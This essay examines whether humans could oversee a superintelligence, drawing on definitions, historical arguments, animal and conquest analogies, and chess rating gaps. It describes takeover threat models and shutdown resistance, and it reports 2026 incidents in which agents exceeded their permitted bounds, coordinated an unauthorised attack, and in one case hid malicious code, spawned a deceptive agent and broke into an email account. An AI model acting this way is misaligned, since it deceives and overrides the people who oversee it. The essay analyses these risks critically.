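# Managing Superintelligence: The Capability Gap Between Humans and Far More Capable AI

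## What superintelligence is and what managing it would mean

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every domain of thought. Researchers want to know whether people could stay in charge of such a system. People usually manage a worker or a machine by checking its work, foreseeing mistakes, and stepping in when something goes wrong. All of these get harder when the manager is less capable than the worker or machine. This difference in ability is the capability gap, and how well people could manage a superintelligence depends largely on which of these methods still work as the gap grows.

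### Definitions

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good gave an early definition that writers still quote. He described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design one better than itself, which could then design an even better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

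Good's definition requires the machine to outperform everyone at everything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a slightly lower bar in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that made the word common. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", so humans could still hold their lead in a few domains. The definition doesn't specify which humans, and the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online group that worked through the book, quoted it with a warning that it was vague. Bostrom's 1997 definition, as given in an online encyclopedia entry by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala, was stricter on this point. It made the comparison with "the best human brains", in fields including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The stricter standard is the useful one for questions of management,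 since whoever had to oversee a superintelligence would presumably be among the ablest people available, with good tools.

A finer scale comes from Arbital, a website of explanatory articles on mathematics and AI. Arbital's *Superintelligent* grades a machine's performance within a single domain:

- subhuman: worse than most humans
- par-human: about as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others
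- weakly superhuman: better than all humans most of the time, and than most humans all of the time
- strongly superhuman: better than all humans by a significant margin
- optimal: nothing could do better

A superintelligence has to be strongly superhuman, or else optimal, in every cognitive domain. The definition includes "or else optimal" because performance on some tasks has a ceiling. In tic-tac-toe, a careful child can hold any opponent to a draw, so the capability gap between the child and a superintelligence on this task is zero. Arbital adds that a system trying hard to win a real game against a person might sabotage the other player, so the child can count on a draw only if the contest stays within the rules.

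Superiority in one domain is different from superintelligence and much more familiar. Bostrom recounts that in the late 1950s several experts thought a successful chess machine would get at the core of human intellect, but a special-purpose algorithm on a fast processor was enough to play well. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. An engine built that way can only play chess, and people have lived comfortably with such machines ever since.

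The fact that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world proves little about the risk from superintelligence. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell lists this argument among those he thinks hardly merit an answer. A calculator is better than people only at arithmetic, whereas a system with a general advantage would also be better than its owners at planning, persuading and breaking into computers, which are the skills people would need to notice a problem and respond to it.

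A more serious objection is that general superiority makes no sense. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell accepts the premise and agrees that it would be meaningless to compare the intelligence of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, with that of a search engine. But a machine could exceed people in every dimension that matters, and it might not even need to. Russell points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, and that this has done them little good. That seems enough to answer Kelly's conclusion. His premise still implies that a capability gap is clearest when stated for a particular task, and that any single figure for how much smarter one system is than another needs defending.

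### Supervising, predicting and controlling

"Managing" a superintelligence can mean at least three things, which people often conflate. Supervising it means judging what it does, such as whether its proof is valid or its code is safe to run. Predicting it means knowing beforehand what it will do. Controlling it means being able to change what it does or stop it. The overseer is the person, or the AI system that people already trust, who judges or restrains the superintelligence.

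Controlling an AI, supervising it and predicting it are separate abilities, and having one does not require having either of the others. Suppose a weak chess player runs a strong chess engine on her laptop. She controls it completely, because she can close the lid whenever she likes, but she could not have predicted its last move and cannot tell whether it was good. A few moves later the engine gives checkmate. She did not see it coming, but she can supervise the result, because she knows the rules and can confirm the checkmate by going through the king's possible escapes one at a time. If the engine ran on somebody else's server, where she could only watch, she could still confirm the checkmate but could not stop the engine. If it had opened its last hundred games with the same pawn move, she could also predict its next first move with some confidence, without being able to change it or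 knowing whether the opening is sound.

We can measure how well she supervises if we have the ground truth, meaning correct answers known independently of both her and the system. A much stronger engine could provide those answers for individual moves, and we could compare her verdicts against them to calculate her error rate. The same method works for AI in general as long as someone has the answers. For a superintelligence working at the limit of its abilities, there might be no stronger system to provide them.

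The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is an example of control without supervision outside chess. That afternoon, a large seller on the US markets started an algorithm that sold stock-index futures at a rate tied to trading volume. High-frequency trading programs raised the volume by trading the contracts back and forth among themselves. The selling algorithm treated the extra volume as a sign of a healthy market and sold faster, which pushed prices down further. Thirteen minutes after the selling began, an automatic circuit breaker halted trading in the contract. Trading resumed five seconds later, and prices steadied and soon started to recover. At the worst point, Bostrom writes, the market had lost a trillion dollars. No human judged those trades as they happened, or could have. The breaker worked because its designers had foreseen that prices might move out of control faster than people could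 react. They had to predict the general kind of failure, but not its cause or date.

Bostrom warns against reading too much into the episode, since the programs were not particularly intelligent and superintelligence poses a different kind of danger. One difference is that the trading programs were not trying to get around the breaker, whereas Russell thinks a superintelligence would. People often say that "we can always just switch it off", but he replies that such a system would already have thought of the switch and taken steps against it. It would not need a wish to live to do this, because being turned off would make it fail at almost any objective, and a capable planner would take that into account.

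The first half of this argument, that the system would have a reason to resist, follows fairly directly if the machine plans towards a fixed objective. Russell supports the second half, that its resistance would succeed, mainly with the comparison that people can no more just switch the machine off than they can beat AlphaGo by just putting stones on the right squares. The comparison holds only if the system can act in the real world, which depends on what it has access to. Still, if he is even partly right, the independence in the chess example breaks down for very capable systems. To keep control, the overseer would have to predict what a more intelligent system might do about the off switch.

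Alignment, by contrast, is a property of the system. An aligned system pursues what its developers or users intend. An aligned superintelligence might do no harm even if its overseer could not judge, foresee or stop anything it did. But it is hard to find out whether a given system is aligned, because the evidence would have to come from watching its behaviour or examining how it works, and both are forms of supervision.

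### The worry since 1951

Early in the history of computers, Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, described a learning machine that a schoolmaster would educate without knowing in detail how it worked, using two keys that represented pleasure and pain. If such machines were possible, he wrote in the last paragraph, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In another talk, which Russell quotes, he considered "turning off the power at strategic moments" but supposed that people would feel greatly humbled even if this worked. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic*, he thought the prospect of machines taking control was remote, though not "astronomically remote", and expected it within the next millennium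 if it came at all.

Good's thinking about control changed between 1959 and 1965. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that an explosion of machine-designed machines might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. He thought the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings, which is essentially what is now called alignment. His 1965 paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He added that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". But if people learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, their control is only as good as its advice, and they would need some independent way of judging that advice.

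Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) argued that confinement could not work. It asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over a period of years, as the prisoners experienced time, they would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set them free. Speed is only one possible advantage, alongside number and quality of thought, and Vinge considered it the lesser kind. He thought that building strict rules into the machine's mind would fare no better than confinement, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

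These are thought experiments. The one about the house assumes that the masters act on advice they cannot fully check. That is plausible, since they keep the prisoner for advice, but they could choose not to act on it. The forecasts attached to these arguments have a mixed record. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not ended.

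Russell has compared humanity's prospects to those of gorillas, which live at the mercy of humans. By 2019 he was describing the problem as bad engineering. He argued that developers give machines a fixed objective but cannot specify it completely or predict what a superhuman machine will do to pursue a faulty one.

Four years later, OpenAI raised a version of this worry in a research plan, *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), which stated that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". Developers at the time aligned their models largely by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rated highly. If the raters cannot tell a correct answer from one that merely looks correct, training rewards both. OpenAI concluded that its existing techniques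 would not scale to superintelligence and said it had no solution for steering or controlling such a system. It chose the word "superintelligence" over "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to stress a much higher level of capability.

OpenAI set up a team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured and gave it four years. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on a vast scale to align stronger systems step by step. Its work would include scalable oversight, meaning methods that let an overseer supervise systems more capable than itself. The team would also deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its techniques detected them.

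The announcement's claim that human supervision would fail was an inference from how the training method works. It included no measurement of how quickly supervision gets worse as the capability gap widens. A footnote raised the separate danger that models might learn to detect and undermine supervision during training. The overseer would then lose control of the models as well as the ability to judge them.

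### Where systems stand in late 2026

No system in October 2026 is superintelligent by the definition given here, though some have reached or passed expert level on particular kinds of work. Progress has been fastest in mathematics. When the research organisation Epoch AI released Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* In computer security, OpenAI rated its own model Astra "Critical" in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Astra was the company's first model to reach that level of capability, which is one above the "High" rating it gave an earlier model in February.

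AI performance is less consistent in other areas. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8, a model Anthropic has since superseded, on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are not many, but OpenAI's own figures also suggest that agents often need human help with research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully had required human intervention. Today's systems would therefore get quite different grades on Arbital's scale in different domains. These limitations have not made the systems reliably controllable. Developers' agents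 acted outside their permitted bounds several times in 2026, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August) and Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July).

The difficulty of supervising begins before superintelligence, on any task where the system has overtaken the people checking it. Epoch could mark Astra's answers because it had the correct answers to its own problems. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not released, and new results have no existing answers to check against. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI cautioned that the rest could contain errors, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October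 2026).

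## Comparisons with animals, children and conquered peoples

Nobody has yet had to manage a superintelligence, so much of the argument about whether people could do it draws on other cases in which one side was far more capable than the other. Writers have compared humanity to gorillas in a world run by humans, a small child in charge of an adult, and the Aztec and Inca empires when a few hundred Spaniards arrived.

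### The gorilla problem

Russell's "gorilla problem" is the best known of these comparisons. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes his description of it as the question of "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but people now decide whether gorillas survive.

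The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Humans dominate gorillas and other animals because humans are more intelligent.
- A superintelligence would stand to humans as humans stand to gorillas.
- Therefore the fate of humans would depend on the superintelligence's goals, as the fate of gorillas depends on the goals of humans.

The comparison with gorillas holds even if the machine is not hostile. Few people wish gorillas any harm. Farmers clear the forests where gorillas live because they want the land, conservationists protect what remains because they value the animals, and the gorillas have no influence over which group prevails. The comparison therefore supports a conclusion about who would have control, but not about whether things would go well or badly.

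Russell made the general point in a 2020 Carnegie Council interview with Woodson, saying that no one had come up with "even a plausible story" of how a less intelligent species could control more intelligent machines forever. "Forever" is a high standard, since a method that worked for fifty years would not meet it.

### Brains and culture

According to Transpolitica, people control stronger animals through technology (such as spears and tranquilliser guns), strength of numbers, and cunning. Only cunning is clearly an ability of an individual brain. A person alone in a forest, with no tools and nothing learned from other people, would be no match for a gorilla. This suggests that human dominance may come mostly from cooperation and cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that each generation inherits and adds to, rather than from greater intelligence. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich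 has written a book arguing for this view.

Some of the best experimental evidence comes from Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They reasoned that if humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, children too young for school should beat apes by about the same margin on every kind of task. If humans instead have a special talent for learning from and communicating with others, these children should be ahead mainly on social tasks. The team tested 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans living in sanctuaries and a care centre, and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each took the same 16 tasks, which lasted three to five hours in total. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and choosing a tool. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and solving a problem after watching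 a person solve it.

| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |

Children and chimpanzees scored about the same on the physical tasks, but the children scored about twice as high on the social ones, with the widest gap in copying a solution. A toddler who reasons about objects no better than a chimpanzee can still grow up to do algebra, which a chimpanzee can't. Herrmann and colleagues think this is because early social skills let children absorb what their group already knows. They expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities, but it would be unethical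 to test this by experiment.

One weakness of the study, acknowledged in the paper, is that humans designed and administered the tests. The children also did better on the three physical tasks that required working out a cause before acting, so the human speciality may be a broader grasp of hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons given the same test battery achieved results largely comparable to those of the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar match for ravens. Either these animals are closer in ability than most people assume or the tasks are too coarse to register the differences. If the tasks are too coarse, the tie between toddlers and chimpanzees is weaker evidence of similar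 ability than it seems.

Culture and individual brainpower may not be separate explanations. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems, even though both groups lived in zoos under similar conditions. That fits the idea that a species with more chances to learn from others also evolves to be better at learning alone.

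So the premise about intelligence needs amending. Humans seem to be powerful because their minds are good at pooling knowledge and they have been doing it for a very long time. A superintelligence with no access to other minds or their records might be as helpless as the lone human in the forest, however well it reasoned.

But developers train AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing, so the systems begin with much of the culture that people took thousands of years to record. Gorillas never had comparable access to what humans know. An AI system can also share what it has learned more easily than a person can, because its developers can copy the whole trained model, whereas a human expert has to teach each student.

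Systems have also begun to share information on their own initiative. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that most people once considered rogue agents communicating among themselves to be science fiction, but that all of this has since happened (Constantin, 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*). One example is the July attack on the software platform Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. The evaluation organisation METR reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

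Pooling information during one task falls far short of building up a culture. In the 2020 interview, Russell said nobody knew how to make machines build new concepts on top of old ones. That claim is now dated, since systems produce original mathematics and developers often train new models partly on the output of earlier ones. Still, much practical knowledge exists only in people's skills and habits, and people run the mines, factories and power stations that computers depend on. The cultural objection doesn't remove the worry, but it does mean that a superintelligence would face an organised civilisation with its own tools, which gorillas don't have.

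### Gorillas did not design humans

Gorillas had no part in making humans, which is a bigger problem for the claim that a superintelligence would be to humans what humans are to gorillas. AI developers, at least in principle, choose what a system learns, test it before release, and discard dangerous versions. They can also retrain it if they dislike how it behaves, and they own the computers it runs on.

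The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument, that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" will deal with any serious risk. Russell, who reports the argument, replies that the same societies produced Chernobyl and Fukushima. He adds that a working safety culture consists of people pointing out how things might fail and then preventing it, so it is hardly a reason to stop pointing out risks. This answers Pinker's complaint about raising the alarm, but not the more modest point that humans, unlike gorillas, can prepare.

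Domestication is a closer parallel to AI training than the history of gorillas and humans is. People have, in effect, selected dogs for life in human company, and Herrmann and colleagues note that dogs beat chimpanzees on social tasks while doing worse on physical ones. Selection by one species can evidently shape how another behaves towards it. But humans were more capable than the dogs they selected, whereas developers of a superintelligence would have to select for good behaviour in a system that understood the selection better than they did.

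People who worry about superintelligence often answer the design objection by comparing the developer to evolution and the AI system to humans. Natural selection favoured genes that left more descendants. It gave people desires, such as the desire for sex, that tended to produce descendants in the conditions where their ancestors lived, rather than a desire for as many descendants as possible. Contraception later let people satisfy the desire for sex without having children. Similarly, training might reward a system for one thing and leave it pursuing another that coincided with it during training. The difference might only show once the system was capable enough to achieve the second without the first.

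People's use of contraception is a good counterexample to the idea that whatever shapes a mind controls its goals. It is weaker as a forecast of the goals AI developers will produce. Evolution has no foresight and no way to inspect a brain for unwanted desires and correct them before the next generation, while developers can try to do this with an AI. Human desires also remain connected to reproduction, since many people who use contraception want children and go on to have them.

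The difference between AI development and natural selection matters less if developers cannot supervise well. Natural selection acted only on outcomes. Developers have a large advantage over it when they understand why a system acted as it did, but much less of one when they can see only that the results look good. As the capability gap widens, developers may have to base more of their judgements on how the results look.

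Some writers also use human evolution to argue that AI training could reach a "sharp left turn", a hypothetical stage at which a system's abilities suddenly increase, as human abilities did once evolution had produced brains that could learn much faster than genes could change. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the analogy. He argues that most of what an animal learns dies with it, and that the human leap came when culture allowed people to pass on their learning. In his view, AI training has no such bottleneck to remove, so the human case gives no reason to expect a similar jump.

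*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* accepts for the sake of argument that we can fully explain the leap in human abilities, but argues that evolution could still inform other arguments about AI. It adds that a standard strict enough to rule this out would also rule out almost any reasoning from past cases. That seems right, particularly for contraception, because Pope's explanation concerns how quickly abilities grew and does not settle whether a system's goals will match what its training rewarded.

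### A child in charge of an adult

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Hinton said that asking a person to supervise a much more intelligent system is "like asking a five-year-old child to supervise an extremely tough adult", except that the difference in intelligence could be much greater. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, also quotes his remark that there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling more intelligent ones.

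The comparison with children fits supervision better than the gorilla problem does, because a child and an adult share a language. The adult can explain what he is doing, and the child can ask questions and follow parts of the answer. But the child can't tell a sound explanation from a plausible false one. If the child asks why the adult is moving money out of the family's account, he might accept the answer that the bank needs to count it. A gorilla couldn't be deceived by such a story, so in one respect a shared language makes the less capable party easier to manipulate.

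At the same event Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, described a case of AI deception. Field reports that the case came from a safety evaluation of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. The agent had posted malicious code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent tried to hide what it had done. It created a second agent that posed as a user of the product and argued that the request was reasonable, and broke into the maintainer's email.

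An adult can understand these tricks once somebody points them out, and human fraudsters use them too. The episode supports Hinton's worry that a capable system may try to mislead its supervisor, but it is not evidence of a gap like the one between a five-year-old and an adult. With a gap that wide, the supervisor might not understand the trick even after an explanation.

The child also lacks most of the advantages a human overseer would have. In Hinton's thought experiment, the child did not choose the adult from several candidates, can't test the adult in advance, and has no other adults to consult. Real children depend on adults who mostly want to look after them, and a baby gets what it needs because its mother wants to provide it, without having to supervise her. Adults often employ experts whose work they cannot follow. The comparison is most convincing for an overseer who has to judge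 a system alone, from what the system tells them.

### Small groups that defeated empires

Unlike gorillas and children, the peoples the Spanish conquered were as intelligent as their attackers and lived in large, organised societies. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used these conquests to argue against the assumption that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined before it could take over.

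Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell within about two years. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He promised the emperor a peaceful meeting, ambushed him there and then gave orders through him. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, although some of his opponents had more cannons than he did.

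Kokotajlo argues that none of these men had an overwhelming advantage. Their weapons were better, but defenders could and did kill them. He thinks experience of similar expeditions also gave them an edge in strategy and diplomacy. Local rulers had no such experience and repeatedly failed to predict what the invaders would do. The Incas apparently did not expect Pizarro to kidnap their emperor while he was surrounded by his retinue. Kokotajlo infers that an AI system might take over with abilities only somewhat better than its opponents' and no fantastic new weapon. He also warns that he is not a historian and that a few cases prove nothing about AI.

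Early critics, including the researcher Matthew Barnett, thought Kokotajlo had left out the main cause, disease. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did, and the critics argued that it killed the emperor and his heir, causing the civil war that Pizarro encountered. Kokotajlo responded by restricting his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the restriction after reading three long histories. He had some grounds for withdrawing it, since plague and civil war played no part in Albuquerque's success. Even if an epidemic had killed nine in ten Incas, Pizarro's 168 soldiers would still have faced a far larger population. But a society that has just lost most of its people and its leaders may be much weaker than an intact society of the same size, because nobody is left to organise the survivors.

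Historians object, more basically, that the small group was never really alone. The historian Matthew Restall stressed that Indigenous allies vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. Publishers Weekly's review of his book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* describes the conquest he portrays as "in many respects a civil war between natives". Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviewed eight recent books and called the usual question, how so few Spaniards defeated such massive empires, misleading. The books put much less weight on technology and disease than popular accounts do. They describe groups such as the Tlaxcalans, who joined the Spaniards to pursue their own political aims.

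Kokotajlo's own figures support the historians here. He writes that Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had. By the final assault in 1521, though, Cortés had roughly 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders, so the two armies could have been about the same size. The surprising part is how a few hundred foreigners came to lead one of them and ended up ruling their allies as well as their enemies.

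Kokotajlo noted the importance of allies from the start and gave it more prominence in a later talk. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes a takeover as a diplomatic process in which the winner persuades people to obey and gains new supporters with each victory. An AI takeover of this kind would look more like a contest between groups of people, some of them advised by an AI system, than a war between humans and machines. The advised side would win, and by then the AI would effectively be in charge. The Tlaxcalans had good reason to want help against the Aztecs, and they did receive favoured treatment afterwards, but they also helped bring in a power that later broke its treaties with its allies.

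I would not draw much more than this from the conquests. The conquistadors were human, so their success is weak evidence about a gap in general intelligence. The sample is also skewed towards winners. When asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen other parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and said that Cortés and Pizarro had nearly met the same end.

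### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

All these comparisons involve creatures that evolved to compete with one another, and some critics think this makes them misleading. Pinker complains that gloomy forecasts "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, says that AI systems will have no instinct for self-preservation and no jealousy unless people build these in. Both points have some merit, since gorillas have dominance hierarchies but no power over humans, which shows that the drive to dominate is separate from the ability to do it.

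Russell replies that a machine doesn't need the drive, because staying switched on helps with almost any objective. Transpolitica makes a comparison with money. People want very different things from life, but nearly all would find more money useful. Similarly, systems with quite different goals would all have reasons to acquire computing power, protect themselves from interference, and stop anyone from changing their goals. Philosophers call these instrumental goals, because a system pursues them as means to something else.

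Greater intelligence would not necessarily correct a bad objective either. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which does not start refusing to visit addresses divisible by 17 as its driving improves. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand that it was causing people problems. Russell agrees that it might well understand this, but argues that it would have no reason to care unless its objective gave it one.

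Christiano's example shows an instrumental goal on a small scale. The Claude agent had a challenge to complete and the maintainer was in the way, but nobody has suggested that it wanted power over the maintainer. Getting past one person during one task is much less than seeking control in general. The argument that a system would seek general control depends on the system planning far ahead towards a lasting objective and expecting control to be worth the effort and risk. A system that translates a document and then stops has little reason to take over a power station. Pinker and LeCun are therefore right that intelligence alone does not lead to domination, but, as Russell argues, leaving out the emotions would not be enough to prevent it.

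### A possibility without a probability

The comparisons are useful for refuting the claim that people are bound to stay in charge of a superintelligence. Physical strength did not save the gorillas, making a mind does not guarantee control of its goals, and large societies have lost to small groups that found allies. Anyone who makes the claim has to explain why none of this could apply, and Russell complains that sceptics have not done so. But the comparisons show only that control might fail, not that it probably will.

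To estimate a probability from past cases, we would need a fair number of them, chosen without regard to how they ended and similar to the case of humans and superintelligent AI. Humans and gorillas give us only one case. There are more conquests, but people remember them because they succeeded. No past case includes a less capable party that designed the more capable one, tested it and could read some of its reasoning.

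Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's head, said in September 2026 that this figure was "not grounded on science". Constantin reports that Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The bus example is a sound reason to act on a 10% risk, but it isn't evidence that the risk is 10%. Christiano told a Toronto audience that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Comparisons with gorillas, children or conquistadors can't produce either forecast, and better estimates would have to start with how large the capability gap might be.

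## How large the gap could be and how it is measured

There is no scale for general thinking ability, so nobody can say how many times more capable than a person a superintelligence would be. Some board games do have a scale for skill, and machines have been far better than people at several of them for years. Those games show what happens when one side is far more capable, including some ways the weaker side can compensate.

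### Speed, number and quality

Speed superintelligence is one of three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguishes. Pablo's wiki entry, *Speed superintelligence*, describes it as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. At 100 times human speed, a year's worth of thinking takes 3.65 days, so an overseer who took a weekend off would find that the system had done more than six months' worth of thinking. At the million-fold speed that Vinge imagined, a year's worth takes about 32 seconds. The reading group's summary, *Superintelligence 5*, adds that the outside world would seem very slow to such a system.

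A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects working together. Leo and Pablo's *Collective superintelligence* gives Bostrom's condition that its overall performance must vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Those systems presumably include today's companies and scientific communities, so this is a high bar. Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". It could do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all.

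A human organisation could match some of an AI's advantages, most easily its numbers, at least at first. A government could hire thousands of analysts to check the work of thousands of copies, provided the work divides into pieces that one person can check. But developers can start another copy of a trained model whenever they have a spare computer, while a new human expert takes decades to raise and train.

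Speed is harder to match. A large staff can make up for slower human thinking when the work can be divided, as when a hundred people each read one of a hundred documents, but not when each step of the reasoning depends on the one before. Preparation helps a little, since people can decide in advance what should trigger a halt and have a machine apply the rule, as a circuit breaker did in the Flash Crash.

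An organisation may not be able to match a more capable mind by adding people. In 1999 Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move after hearing suggestions from a few strong young players. The crowd played far better than its average member could have, and Kasparov found the game very hard, but he won. Another 50,000 voters probably wouldn't have changed the result.

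*Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), a review of Bostrom's book, questions his division of superintelligence into speed, collective and quality forms. It argues that people became individually intelligent because they needed to model one another, which makes it difficult to separate individual from collective intelligence. This is a fair point about how human minds arose, but the division is still useful to an overseer. More staff can counter an advantage in numbers, and advance preparation can partly counter one in speed, but neither does much about an advantage in quality.

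### The Elo scale

Chess has the best-known measure of a capability gap on a single task. An Elo rating is a score of playing strength in which the difference between two players gives their expected results. If a player's rating is D points below the opponent's, the expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player 400 points behind has D/400 = 1, so the expected score is 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 9%. The grandmaster Andrew Tang once got exactly this result against an early version of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. He took 4 points out of a possible 44, from one win and six draws, according to Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero*.

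| Rating deficit | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |

Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human chess player, was rated 2804 in December 2026, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). The engine Stockfish 17.1 was rated 3792, the highest on the May list of CCRL (2026), a volunteer group that tests chess programs. Under the Elo formula, this 988-point difference means Carlsen would be expected to score about one point in every 296 games, most likely from two draws.

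The formula may overstate the human's chances by a factor of more than ten, based on an estimate from Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on handicap versions of Leela. In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025), he wrote that he was "pretty sure" one of those versions would win every normal game against any human. He thought it might give up a draw if the two played many thousands of games.

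The figure of 988 is questionable partly because it is the difference between ratings from two separate pools. FIDE, the international chess federation, rates people on their games against people, and CCRL rates programs on their games against programs. An Elo rating is meaningful only relative to other players in the same pool. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, by Graham Banks, lists Stockfish 18 at 4093 in one chess variant with shuffled starting positions and at 3829 in another. Banks strongly advises readers to compare other lists. The last two digits of 988 are therefore meaningless, though the gap between the best engine and the best human is probably somewhere around 1,000 points.

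A rating is calculated from game results, so it does not show how much better one player thinks than another. Like tic-tac-toe, draughts on the 64-square board has a ceiling. Computer scientists proved in 2007 that it ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Nobody has solved chess, but Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* reports that the vast majority of games between engines now end in draws. If a perfect player beat Stockfish in one game out of five and drew the other four, Stockfish would score 40% and be rated only 70 points lower. Chess engines may be near the top of their scale, but nobody knows where the top is for science or political strategy, or whether there is one.

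### Playing with a piece missing

Chess players have long evened up games by having the stronger player start without one of the pieces. The handicap needed to make the result even is a second measure of the gap, and it doesn't depend on comparing rating lists. It is also more relevant to management, because an overseer would normally start with other advantages, such as owning the computers.

The developers of Leela Chess Zero have tried this repeatedly with strong players:

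| Human side | Leela started without | Time limits | Score (human–Leela) |
|---|---|---|---|
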